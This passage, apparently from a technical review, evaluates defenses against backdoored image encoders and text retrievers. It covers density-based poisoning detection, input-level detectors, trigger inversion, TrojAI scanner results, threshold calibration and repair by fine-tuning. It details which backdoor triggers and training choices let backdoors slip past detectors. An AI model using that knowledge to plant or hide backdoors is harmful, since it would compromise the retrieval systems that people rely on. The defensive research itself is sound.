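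The defender trains CLIP on the suspect data and embeds the training images in random batches of 1,024. At 0.01% poisoning, a poisoned image has a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch ($0.9999^{1023}$). Its nearest neighbors are then clean images, and they are far away, because the model places triggered images in a region of their own. One of the scores that Huang and colleagues used, the simplified local outlier factor, compares an image $q$ with its $k$ nearest neighbors:

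$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,\mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbor. If that distance is 0.6 for $q$ and 0.3 for each of its neighbors, the score is 2. A clean image of a rare subject scores near 1 if its neighbors are about as isolated as it is.

On a ResNet-50 image encoder, this score had an AUROC between 97.1% and 99.9% for nine backdoor attacks. On a vision transformer, its AUROC ranged from 71% to 98% and was lowest for an attack that succeeded only 19% of the time. Cognitive Distillation, a detector developed for classifiers, did well on many of the attacks, but its AUROC fell to 49% on one ResNet attack and 8% on one transformer attack. The density methods processed more than two million pairs in 15 minutes on four GPUs.

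Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a related measure and retrained the ResNet model. The ASR fell below 1% for all but two attacks, where it was slightly higher. Accuracy barely changed, partly because many outliers were junk, such as pictures of the notice "this image is no longer available".

The detector also found 798 images with the same caption about a birthday cake. No attacker is known to have planted them. Huang and colleagues ran an adapted version of Neural Cleanse on a public CLIP model trained on a related, larger dataset, and the trigger it recovered moved 98.9% of test images to the birthday-cake caption. The trigger acts as a backdoor, though probably an unintended one, like the natural feature that Wang and colleagues found in OpenAI's text encoder.

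In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) train image encoders on unlabeled images with 1% poisoning and treat unusually dense neighborhoods, rather than sparse ones, as suspicious. The different poisoning rates probably explain most of the contradiction. One percent of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 is 500, so a poisoned image has hundreds of others like it nearby. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of poisoned images in a batch, the distance from a poisoned image to its neighbors also dropped sharply, while the distance for clean images hardly changed. A defender with a log of queries does not know what share carry a trigger, so does not know whether to look for sparse or dense neighborhoods.

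DIFT checks the embeddings during training. After each epoch, it selects the images whose embeddings are most densely packed, then drops those close to known clean images from the selection, since clean images can also be densely packed. It keeps the suspect images that recur across epochs and adds similar training images to the set. Finally, it fine-tunes the encoder to push the suspect images' embeddings apart and resumes training on the rest of the data.

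Against CTRL, the attack that adds a faint pattern over the whole image, DIFT reduced the ASR from a range of 49% to 99% to at most 5.3% across nine combinations of dataset and training algorithm, while accuracy fell by 0.1 to 4.4 points. Filtering with a standard density-based clustering algorithm and then retraining left an ASR of 37% to 75%. Without DIFT's fine-tuning step, the ASR in one setting remained at 86%, even though the detector had already found the poisoned images. DIFT also reintroduces the need for labels, because it requires ten clean images per class.

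### Checking one input at a time

A defender without the training data can still inspect inputs as they arrive. *DeDe* does this with a decoder trained to rebuild an image from its embedding and a few visible patches, with 90% of the image hidden. At test time the detector hides 99%, so the reconstruction depends almost entirely on the embedding. If a trigger moves the embedding of a cat picture into the region for airplanes, the reconstruction won't look like the cat. The detector flags an input when its reconstruction error exceeds 1.5 times the average error in training.

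This approach doesn't need the triggered embedding to be an outlier, so it suits backdoors that hide their targets among ordinary embeddings. Its AUROC was 99.7% against DRUPE, an attack that moves triggered embeddings closer to the clean distribution. The decoder can learn from unlabeled images from outside the encoder's training set, but this may reduce accuracy. The AUROC against BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP with an optimized trigger, fell from 92.5% to 79.8% when the decoder learned from STL-10 instead of ImageNet.

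*BackdoorIDS* reports much weaker results for DeDe in a retest with STL-10. DeDe caught 89% of triggered images for BadEncoder but only 7% for BadVision, an attack on the image encoder of a vision-language model. It also wrongly flagged 19% to 30% of clean images.

The BackdoorIDS detector needs no extra data. It divides an image into 256 patches and hides them one by one in random order, computing the embedding at each step until three quarters are hidden. While a trigger is visible, it controls the embedding, so hiding other patches changes little. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, the embedding jumps to where the rest of the image belongs. A clean image's embedding should drift more smoothly. The detector then groups the embeddings with a density-based clustering algorithm, whose radius it sets from the spread of the first five embeddings, and raises an alarm if it finds more than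 one cluster.

The detector caught 83% to 97% of triggered images in five attack settings, but it also flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones. In the BadEncoder setting, where 5% of the test images carried a trigger, it would raise about 48 correct alarms and 165 false ones per thousand images. If the defender rejects every flagged image, accuracy on clean images drops from 79% to 66%. A larger clustering radius lowers the false positive rate but also lowers the detection rate somewhat.

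DeDe is hard to adapt to text. The detector can hide parts of an image in 192 small steps, but it has only nine large steps for a nine-word question. Hiding "rice" in a question about how long cooked rice keeps would make even a clean encoder's embedding change sharply. If the trigger is the topic itself, hiding it also removes the query's meaning, and the two effects look the same. A text version of DeDe would have to write a question from its embedding and tell a harmless paraphrase from a different question.

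### What each method requires

| Method | Needs the poisoned training data | Access to the encoder | Other requirements | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Yes | The defender trains the model | Class labels | Training examples |
| Density scores on CLIP data | Yes | The defender trains the model | None | Training pairs |
| DIFT | Yes | Control over training | Ten clean images per class | Training examples |
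| DeDe | No | Embeddings | Unlabeled images to train the decoder | Each new input |
| BackdoorIDS | No | Embeddings | None | Each new input |
| Trigger inversion, such as DECREE or Patronus | No | Weights, to compute gradients | Clean inputs, sometimes a clean reference | The model |

Of these methods, only trigger inversion can check a downloaded checkpoint for a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. DeDe and BackdoorIDS can detect a backdoor only once a triggered input arrives. A defender can also run the spectral, clustering and density tests on a log of past queries instead of training data, but the log has to contain triggered queries. If the trigger is a rare token such as "cf", the log probably won't contain any until the attacker uses it.

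## Classifier-era detectors measured on backdoored retrievers

A log of past queries is most likely to contain triggered queries when the trigger is an ordinary word. Xu and colleagues tested seven detectors in that favorable case. They backdoored a retriever to react to the word "author", adapted the detectors to it, and measured how well each one separated questions containing the word from other questions.

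### The test

Xu and colleagues backdoored two text retrievers, E5 and Contriever, used by a search agent, a language model that searches several times before it answers. For each untargeted backdoor, they trained the retriever for two epochs on 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones. They trained the targeted backdoor on nearly the same mix, and it makes the retriever return an existing encyclopedia article about Pavia Cathedral whenever the question contains "author". The detector results apparently cover only E5, because the answer scores reported with them match E5's.

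The detectors score 1,000 unmodified MuSiQue questions, 30 of which contain the trigger word "author". In each of 200 runs, a detector that has to learn from data gets 128 unlabeled questions drawn at random, about four of them triggered on average, and scores the other 872. The 200 runs show how much a result depends on the sample, but they all reuse the same 30 triggered questions. With so few, an AUROC of about 80% has a standard error of roughly five points, and more runs don't reduce it.

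In the test, the detectors score only the user's question, but in use the retriever receives that question joined to a query that the agent writes. The backdoored retrievers returned the cathedral article at least once for 1.8% to 2.7% of the questions without the trigger, perhaps because the agent used the word "author" in one of its queries. A detector that scores only the user's question would miss those cases.

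### Rewriting the detectors for a model without classes

Spectral signatures and activation clustering needed the least change. Both now work on the query embeddings of all questions together instead of one class at a time. The spectral version finds the leading direction in the embeddings of the 128 sampled questions and uses it to score every other question. The clustering version reduces the embeddings to at most 50 principal components, splits the sample in two with k-means, and treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. A question scores high if it is closer to the smaller cluster's center than to the larger one's.

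The entries named after Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO search for a trigger in the form of one trainable token vector $u$, which they add to the front of each question. If $R_\theta(x)$ is the suspect model's embedding of question $x$, the shift that $u$ causes is

$$D_\theta(x,u) = 1 - \cos\big(R_\theta(x), R_\theta(x\oplus u)\big)$$

The search minimizes

$$L(u) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_\theta(x,u) - \alpha\, D_{\theta_0}(x,u)\big] + 0.01\,\Omega(u)$$

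where $\theta_0$ is a clean reference retriever, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $\Omega$ keeps the length of $u$ close to that of a typical token vector. The search therefore looks for a vector that moves the suspect's embeddings a lot and the reference's embeddings little. Because the loss measures each shift inside one model, the two models don't have to place queries in the same output space. Both must accept the same inserted vector, though, so in practice the reference has to be a close relative of the suspect, such as its base model.

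With $\alpha = 0.5$, the reference cancels only half of a shift that both models share. Suppose the real trigger shifts the suspect by 0.8 and the reference by 0.1. It scores 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. A vector that shifts both models by 1.6 scores 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, so the search selects it instead. At $\alpha = 1$, that vector would score 0. Wang and colleagues found natural trigger-like vectors in clean CLIP text encoders, which suggests that such a vector is possible.

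After the search, a question's score is the highest cosine similarity between $u$ and the token vectors of its words. The score is therefore high when the question contains a word similar to the recovered trigger, which suits a trigger like "author".

The Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO entries run the same code and differ only in their random draws, so the study compares six different detectors rather than seven. Neither entry has the mask and anomaly index of Neural Cleanse or the word probabilities of PICCOLO, so the results are little evidence of how the original methods would perform.

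### Three tests that disturb the query

The remaining detectors change a question slightly and measure the effect. TopK instability inserts eight common words, such as "please" or "briefly", one at a time and compares the retrieved documents with the original results. For each word it calculates the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared documents divided by the number of distinct documents across both lists. If the retriever first returns A, B and C and then A, B and D, the lists share two of four distinct documents and the distance is 0.5. The score is the average distance over the eight words.

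RAP was originally a defense for text classifiers that trains a perturbation to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. Xu and colleagues replaced the trained perturbation with the same eight words and measured how far each one moves the query's embedding.

STRIP comes from image classification. As *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes it, the detector perturbs an image repeatedly and calculates the entropy of the predicted classes, which tends to be lower for a triggered image because the prediction changes less. For retrieval, Xu and colleagues join the first half of a question to the second halves of eight other questions, pool the documents that come back, and calculate

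$$H(x) = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the share of the pool taken up by document $d$. With three documents per search, the pool has 24 entries. If they are all different, the entropy is $\ln 24 \approx 3.18$. If the cathedral article appears in all eight lists and the other 16 entries differ, it is 2.48. But when the trigger is in the second half of the question, none of the eight mixtures contains it, so the test has nothing to react to.

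The final scores for RAP and STRIP are the distance from the median in units of the median absolute deviation, so unusually high and unusually low values both count as suspicious. This can weaken a good signal. If the inserted words move triggered queries less than they move 80% of clean ones, ranking by the size of the movement gives an AUROC of 20%, a separation of 30 points. Ranking by distance from the median gives an AUROC of only 60%, a separation of 10 points, if the clean values are symmetric around the median. Part of the gap between RAP and TopK, which insert the same words, may come from this step.

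TopK and STRIP also search a reduced collection of passages associated with the questions and the first 50,000 passages of the corpus. A full index would have more near ties around third place, so inserted words would change the results for ordinary questions more often. It is unclear whether that would make triggered questions easier or harder to detect.

### Which detectors separated the questions

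The table gives each detector's separation, out of a possible 50 points. The last column gives the plain average AUROC for a defender who always treats high scores as suspicious.

| Detector | Separation, untargeted | Separation, targeted | Mean AUROC, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 46.5 | 40.4 | 82.3% |
| TopK instability | 44.6 | 34.0 | 16.1% |
| Activation clustering | 41.2 | 35.3 | 68.1% |
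| Inversion, "PICCOLO" entry | 40.0 | 26.7 | 67.7% |
| Inversion, "Neural Cleanse" entry | 38.2 | 25.0 | 64.3% |
| STRIP | 20.6 | 22.3 | 72.3% |
| RAP | 11.4 | 6.3 | 43.7% |

Xu and colleagues describe both RAP and STRIP as close to chance. That description fits RAP's result on the targeted backdoor, since random scores would land about 4 points from 50% on this test set. STRIP's result is 22 points from 50%, which is too far to be explained by chance.

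All the detectors except STRIP separated the targeted backdoor less well than the untargeted one, perhaps because the targeted backdoor places triggered queries among ordinary questions near the cathedral article.

### The direction a defender would have to guess

Separation gives a detector full credit even when it ranks the triggered questions last. The gap between separation and mean AUROC indicates how often this happened. For activation clustering on the targeted backdoor, the AUROC was 35.3 points from 50% on average, but the mean AUROC was only 18.1 points above 50%. If every run had been equally far from 50%, about a quarter of them would have had an AUROC below 50%. The same calculation gives about one run in five or six for the two inversion entries and one in ten for spectral signatures.

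In a wrong-way run of activation clustering, the triggered questions were nearer to the larger cluster. The split reflected some other difference between questions, and most of the triggered ones happened to fall on one side.

TopK's AUROC on the targeted backdoor was 16%, well below chance, because inserted words generally changed the results less for triggered questions than for ordinary ones. The trigger probably dominates the query and keeps the cathedral article in first place. A defender who expected a backdoor to make retrieval unstable would mistake nearly all the triggered questions for clean ones. Looking for unusually stable results would work well here, but an untargeted backdoor could shift the results either way, and Xu and colleagues don't report the direction for it.

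### The missing clean retriever

Questions that contain "author" are mostly about books and writers, so a detector might separate them from other questions even in a clean retriever. Running the same seven detectors on the original E5 would show how much of the separation comes from the topic. None of the study's detector tables, including those in the appendices, covers a clean retriever.

Another part of the study suggests that this matters. Xu and colleagues also ran spectral signatures on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, of which only 8 contain "author". A random sample of 128 contains one of them on average, and about a third of samples contain none. If the leading direction were linked to "author" only because the sample contained triggered questions, the samples without any would give an AUROC about 8 points from 50% by chance. Even if all the other samples gave perfect results, the average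 distance from 50% would be at most about 36 points, below the reported 44.3.

The leading direction separated the "author" questions even when it was computed from samples that contained none. Tran and colleagues' explanation, that a few distant points pull the leading direction toward themselves, cannot account for this. The main variation among ordinary questions may already set questions about authors apart, in which case the clean model would show the same separation. Or the backdoor training may have pushed triggered queries far out along a direction in which ordinary queries already varied. Only a test on the clean model could distinguish these explanations.

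The weights do have some influence on spectral separation. When Xu and colleagues trained the backdoored model a little further to conceal the backdoor, the separation on MuSiQue fell from 46.5 to 29.3, although the attack still worked. A clean E5 could score higher or lower than 29.3.

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* tested KillBadCode, a detector that looks for unusual tokens, in code search. KillBadCode removed 55% to 70% of the poisoned snippets, but it flagged exactly the same tokens on a clean collection. None of those tokens was a trigger, and the poisoned snippets it removed just happened to contain them.

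### From AUROC to false alarms

Suppose a defender receives 1,000 questions, 30 of them triggered, as in the MuSiQue test. Suppose also that the scores of clean and triggered questions follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the defender can set the threshold exactly. Each AUROC then determines how many false alarms the defender must accept.

| Detector and backdoor | AUROC | Triggered questions caught if 5% of clean ones raise an alarm (about 49) | False alarms needed to catch 24 of 30 |
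|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, untargeted, direction always known | 96.5% | 25 | about 40 |
| Spectral signatures, targeted, direction always known | 90.4% | 17 | about 150 |
| Spectral signatures, targeted, high scores suspicious | 82.3% | 11 | about 310 |
| Inversion ("PICCOLO"), targeted, high scores suspicious | 67.7% | 5 | about 560 |

Even in the best case, most of the alarms are false. The real numbers could differ considerably, since spectral scores are squares and have a long upper tail. An average AUROC also doesn't show the spread between runs. On TriviaQA, the "Neural Cleanse" entry had a mean AUROC of 90% for the untargeted backdoor but a standard deviation of 20 points, so a defender who ran it once could get a much worse result.

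For their supplementary measures, Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on the clean test questions, which requires knowing which questions are clean. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a study of poisoned document collections, takes the more realistic approach of setting its detectors' thresholds on 500 clean questions and measuring false alarms on 200 others.

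Setting the threshold on calibration questions can also go wrong when the trigger is an ordinary word, because some of those questions may contain it. Among 500 questions like those in MuSiQue, about 15 would include "author". Suppose the defender wants 1% false alarms and sets the threshold so that 5 of the 500 exceed it. Even if the detector scored every triggered question above every clean one, only 5 of the roughly 15 triggered questions would exceed the threshold, and the detector would catch about a third of triggered questions in later use.

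### Other tests on backdoored retrievers

No other study appears to have run detectors of this kind on the queries of a backdoored general-purpose text retriever. The closest experiments are in code search, where the detectors look for poisoned documents instead of triggered queries and perform much worse.

*Backdooring Neural Code Search* tests activation clustering and spectral signatures on 16 combinations of model, target word and trigger. In all 16, activation clustering did worse than random flagging, since it flagged a larger share of the clean snippets than of the poisoned ones. For the target word "file" on one model, for example, it flagged 27% of the clean snippets and 17% of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures did better than random flagging in four combinations, by about one percentage point at most.

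The backdoors in these models were also weak. On average, they raised a poisoned snippet from the middle of the ranking to about the top 11%, while the targeted backdoor in E5 put the cathedral article first in more than 99.8% of searches. A stronger effect on the ranking probably requires a larger shift in the embeddings, which would be easier to detect. That, along with the missing clean control, may explain some of the difference from the results of Xu and colleagues.

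The stronger code-search attack in *Exploring the Security Threats* put a poisoned snippet in the top ten results for 51% to 66% of targeted queries. Spectral signatures found none of its poisoned snippets, and activation clustering found 55% to 75%. The activation clustering result is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report a false-alarm rate, and flagging half of all snippets at random would find about half of the poisoned ones.

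A defender can also examine the document collection, but this helps only if the attacker has added something to it. Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for anomalous clusters among the embedded documents before connecting a language model to them. Long and colleagues tried to filter out the passages planted by their grammar-error attack, BaD-DPR (*Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*, 2024), but neither the passages' likelihood under GPT-2 nor the norm of their embeddings separated them from ordinary Wikipedia text.

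Rewriting the queries worked much better. Long and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase the ungrammatical questions, and the share that retrieved a planted passage in the top five fell from 6.6% to 0.1%, slightly below the rate for error-free questions. They consider this defense impractical because developers would have to set it up before knowing of an attack, and note that a paraphrase can change a question's meaning. It would also do little against "author", which a paraphrase may well keep.

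*DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes editing a Contriever model so that a chosen question retrieves an instruction to trust only the supplied documents. It then looks for traces of the edit in the weights, rather than the inputs, by comparing the singular values of each edited layer with those of clean versions. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1, was about 0.000008. Singular values measure how strongly a layer stretches its inputs but not in which directions, so an edit that redirects a few queries can leave the singular values almost unchanged.

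## From a scan score to a verdict on a model

A defender deciding whether to install a retriever needs a judgment about the model, and separating triggered queries from clean ones does not provide it. Scanners that test whole models compute a number for each checkpoint, such as the size of DECREE's mask, and raise an alarm if it falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The threshold determines how many clean models raise an alarm and how many backdoored ones pass.

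### Ranking many models and judging one

The largest public test of model scanners was TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams submitted detectors, which the standards institute NIST ran on models the teams had not seen. Each detector gave a probability that a model had a backdoor. At first, the program scored these probabilities mainly by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 per model, while answering 0.9 for a clean model gives a loss of 2.3.

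The early detectors' probabilities were often on the right side of 0.5 but badly calibrated. Teams spent much of their time adjusting them and clipping extreme values, and the program eventually made AUROC its main measure. In one test on sentiment classifiers, Indiana University's detector had an AUROC of 79%, so it ranked the models much better than chance, but its cross-entropy of 0.79 was worse than it would have been had the detector answered 0.5 every time. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it needs no threshold, but a defender with one checkpoint has no other models to rank it against.

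The table gives the AUROC of the trigger inversion methods in TrojAI's text rounds. A dash means that the final report lists no result.

| Models and date | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 94% | 95% | – |
| Sentiment classifiers, April 2021 | 94% | 79% | – |
| Named-entity recognition, May 2021 | 92% | 83% | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 92% | 84% | – |
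| Summary round, January 2022 | 92% | 75% | 85% |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 100% | – | 100% |

None of these tasks is document retrieval. The perfect scores in 2024 also came from a favorable setting, because the program fine-tuned all its large language models from public ones. Reese and colleagues note that detection is much easier when a detector can examine how a model differs from a single source model.

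The inclusion rules also helped the detectors. A backdoored language model entered the 2024 round only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, some stayed accurate and others fell to about chance. In the same experiment on question-answering models from 2023, the median AUROC fell by only a little, less than five points.

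### Three ways to set the threshold

A fixed threshold is the simplest rule. The defender scans models of the same type that are known to be clean or backdoored, picks a cutoff that separates the two groups, and applies it to every new model. Jindal and colleagues recommend calibrating CLIP-Inspector this way on a small set. A small set is enough to check that a cutoff is roughly right, but not to establish that false alarms are rare, and the 15 clean models in the Patronus test have the same limitation. Ruling out a false-alarm rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 clean models with no alarms.

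A clean fine-tuned model can cross a fixed threshold because its embeddings are distributed differently. Suppose a company trains a retriever only on tax questions. Training never has to separate cooking questions from football questions, so the model may place them close together. If a defender scans it with general questions whose average similarity is already 0.6, adding a harmless word to them could push the average over a collapse threshold of 0.65. Scanning with tax questions, or measuring the rise in similarity instead of its level, would reduce these false positives.

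The defender can also compare the suspect model with benign fine-tunes of the same base model, using the outlier test from Neural Cleanse on models instead of labels. Suppose nine benign fine-tunes score between 0.30 and 0.38, with a median of 0.34 and a median absolute deviation of 0.02. A suspect that scores 0.45 has an anomaly index of 0.11 / (1.4826 × 0.02) = 3.7, above the usual cutoff of 2.

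The test needs enough fine-tunes that resemble the suspect, and most of them have to be clean. If the nine models are general-purpose and the suspect is a clean legal retriever, its specialty alone may make it an outlier. Adding legal, medical and code retrievers to the group might raise the median absolute deviation to 0.06, which would lower the suspect's index to 1.2. But a backdoored model that scored 0.50 would then have an index of only 1.8 and would pass.

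With a trusted copy of the base model, the defender can search for an insertion that affects the suspect but not the base model. This requires one trusted model instead of many. However, a harmless fine-tune also looks suspicious wherever training changed how the model represents a word. In contract law, for example, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Adding that word to a query should therefore move the query toward contract cases in a legal retriever, but may move it toward texts about thoughtfulness in the base model.

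### Why a threshold does not carry over

The same cutoff can give different error rates even within one study. Feng and colleagues used DECREE's threshold of 0.1 for every encoder. It gave two false alarms among the 30 clean ResNet18 encoders, the smallest architecture they tested, and none among the other 81 clean encoders. Two cases are too few to establish a difference between architectures, but the overall false alarm rate of 2% may not apply to ResNet18.

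A threshold also depends on the scanner's settings. Jindal and colleagues found that reducing the number of images from 1,000 to 500 lowered the success rate of CLIP-Inspector's recovered triggers by 5% to 10%, and reducing it to 100 lowered the rate by 50% to 60%. A threshold chosen for a scan with 1,000 images would miss backdoors in a scan with fewer.

TrojAI's evaluators tested this problem by taking detectors built for each of three rounds of image classifiers and running them on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detector did well on the round it was built for and poorly on the rounds before and after. Another team's later submissions carried over to other rounds better than its earlier ones. The comparison used cross-entropy, which penalizes bad calibration, so some detectors that scored poorly may have ranked the models well. Such detectors would still fail a defender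 who relies on a fixed threshold.

The evaluators also found that many detectors coped with changes in architecture and source dataset but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as learning rate and number of epochs. This is a problem for defenders because these settings vary among people who fine-tune retrievers, and attackers can choose their own. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues found that the performance of both trigger inversion and meta-classifiers depended heavily on how intensely they trained the backdoor. Backdoors planted with more aggressive or more conservative training were significantly harder to detect.

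The broadest evidence comes from *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (Quan Zhao, Linkang Du and colleagues, 2026), which examines detectors that need no clean samples and make no assumptions about the attack. Such detectors would therefore suit a defender who knows little about a downloaded model. Their published results were strong, but researchers had rarely tried them on pre-trained models.

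The benchmark contained more than 30,000 models and covered common backdoor attacks. Existing data-free methods failed on most of the pre-trained models. The researchers describe this as a false sense of security, which suggests that missed backdoors were the main problem. They improved the methods, but serious weaknesses remained. They then added convergence speed, or how quickly an optimization settles, as a signal. It helped them trace the cause of the remaining failures and build a detector that outperformed the existing ones, though they still consider the problem unsolved. Recording convergence speed during trigger inversion on a retriever would take little compute, but its normal range would also need calibrating for each family of models.

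Published error rates are a poor guide for choosing a scanner. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defenses, concludes that their evaluations differ so much that a fair comparison is nearly impossible.

### Fifty-nine alarms and nine backdoors

Even a well-calibrated scanner raises mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 checkpoints have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It flags 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so about 15% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

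In general, if a share $\pi$ of models has a backdoor, $r$ is the scanner's recall and $f$ its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If only one checkpoint in 1,000 had a backdoor, under 2% of alarms would be correct. Nobody knows what share of public retrievers have backdoors, so a defender can't calculate how likely an alarm is to be correct. If 1% of models had a backdoor, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half the alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would require scanning about 330 clean models without a single false alarm.

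Requiring two scanners to agree would help if their errors were independent. Two scanners like the one above would then both flag about 8 backdoored models and 2 or 3 clean ones. But the errors probably overlap, because a clean model with a natural shortcut can trigger false alarms in several scanners. Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, but the gains did not always hold on a second set of hidden models.

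### Confirming a recovered trigger

Trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger even when it raises a false alarm, so the defender can test that trigger on the retriever. The test needs queries that the scan did not use, because the trigger may work only on the scan's queries. The defender runs each query with and without the trigger on both the suspect model and the clean reference, then compares the retrieved documents. Each model needs an index built with its own document encoder. Inserting ordinary words of similar length is a useful control, because any extra word changes some results.

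The invented results below are for 200 held-out queries with $k = 5$. Before the insertion, both models found the right document for 150 of them.

| Cause of the alarm | Top-five documents replaced, suspect / reference | Queries that gain the same new document, suspect | Right document still found, suspect / reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that retrieves one planted document | 25% / 8% | 188 | 140 / 148 |
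| Untargeted backdoor | 92% / 9% | 6 | 12 / 147 |
| Honest legal fine-tune, "consideration" | 40% / 30% | 22 | 118 / 126 |

The share of replaced documents is misleading by itself. The planted document takes only one of the five places, so the clean legal model changes more of its results than the model with that backdoor. A defender can detect the planted document because the same text appears for 188 unrelated questions, and the untargeted backdoor because it causes a loss of right answers that does not occur in the reference. Both checks are necessary, since either alone would miss one of the attacks.

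The corpus test can also miss a backdoor whose document the attacker has not planted yet, because the trigger may barely change the ranking of the existing documents. The defender can simulate the missing document by averaging the embeddings of the triggered queries and checking how high a document with that average embedding would rank. The defender must also run this check on the reference, because adding the same word to every query brings the query embeddings somewhat closer together in any model.

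If the scan recovered a vector that matches no token, like the natural backdoor feature in OpenAI's CLIP, the defender should convert it into real words and repeat the measurement with those.

Inspecting a reconstructed trigger is a weaker check than measuring its effect. In an image competition described by Reese and colleagues, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers from eight options. They recognized a clownfish patch 92% of the time but a strawberry patch only 17%, little better than guessing. Word triggers are easier to read, but an ordinary word such as "author" looks harmless.

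A confirmed trigger shows that the model has an exploitable behavior, and the comparison shows whether the reference shares it, but neither shows that someone planted it. The TrojAI evaluators note that an attacker can potentially exploit natural shortcuts too, so a defender deciding whether to deploy the model may reasonably treat shortcuts and planted backdoors the same way. If the reference reacts to the trigger as strongly as the suspect does, the behavior may be a common shortcut or a backdoor that the suspect inherited. Testing an unrelated retriever can help tell these apart.

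### What a negative scan establishes

In the example with 1,000 checkpoints, one backdoored model remains among the roughly 941 that the scanner doesn't flag. A negative scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. This estimate assumes that the scanner's 90% recall holds for the backdoors attackers use. If half of the ten backdoors had triggers it can't find, such as grammatical errors, five or six would remain, and the chance would fall only to about 0.6%.

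The search can also miss a trigger of the kind it looks for. In LMSanitator's early tests, one attempt in 20 succeeded. At that rate, 30 independent attempts would all fail 21% of the time. A report of a clean scan should therefore include the number of restarts, the trigger lengths tried and the vocabulary searched.

A defender can test how reliable a negative result is by planting backdoors in copies of the clean reference and scanning them with the same settings. If the scanner finds 18 of 20, it probably has high recall for similar backdoors. Given the results of Yan and colleagues, the planted set should include weak backdoors and ones trained with different intensity. It should also include triggers that only partly collapse the embeddings. If the scanner finds none of the planted topic triggers, a negative result on the suspect model is not evidence that it has no topic triggers.

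A scan result applies only to the weights that the defender scanned. Fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor, as it did in the CLIP models that DECREE failed to flag. A defender who adapts a retriever to a new domain therefore needs to scan it again, even if it passed the first scan.

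## Repair by clean fine-tuning and pruning

A defender who suspects a backdoor in a retriever can discard the model or try to repair it. The repair that needs the fewest resources is clean fine-tuning, which trains the model further on trusted query–document pairs in the hope of removing the backdoor. Many defenders prune first, setting selected weights or neurons to zero. Both methods have worked on some classifiers, but neither worked when Xu and colleagues tried them on a backdoored text retriever.

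### Why clean pairs can leave a backdoor in place

A network that trains on new material gradually loses what it learned before, because the old and new behavior share the same weights. Wei and colleagues cite this effect, catastrophic forgetting, as the reason fine-tuning can remove backdoors from language models. If the clean queries don't contain the trigger, the training data doesn't show the model what a triggered query should return, so fine-tuning removes the backdoor only if the weights that produce it happen to change enough.

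Clean fine-tuning with a contrastive loss may change a backdoored retriever very little. If $p$ is the softmax probability of the right document, the derivative of InfoNCE with respect to that document's score is $-(1-p)/\tau$. Suppose the right document scores 0.80 and the only negative scores 0.60. At the temperature of 0.01 that Xu and colleagues used, $1-p$ is about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, so the pair contributes almost nothing to the update. A backdoored retriever already ranks documents well for ordinary queries, so many clean pairs will look like this one.

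Clean pairs that contain the trigger can also give a weak signal. Suppose a question with the word "author" scores 0.60 with the right document and 0.90 with the article that the backdoor promotes. A search of the whole corpus would return the promoted article first. But during training, the loss compares the right document only with the other candidates in the batch. If the highest of their scores is 0.40, the loss is again close to zero. If the promoted article were in the batch, the loss would be about (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.01 = 30.

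A defender can make this more likely by using the suspect model's top-ranked documents for each query as negatives. This helps when the trigger is an ordinary word such as "author", which some training questions will contain, but does nothing when it is a rare token such as "cf".

### Idle neurons and small weights

Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning in 2018. The method assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, removes the neurons that respond least, and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. Magnitude pruning, a standard way to compress models, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, regardless of neuron activity.

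The invented neurons below show how the two methods differ.

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Activity on clean inputs | Activity on triggered inputs | Fine-pruning | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| B, used by the backdoor | Large | 0.01 | 1.40 | Removes it | Keeps it |
| C | Small | 0.30 | 0.30 | Keeps it | Removes its weights |

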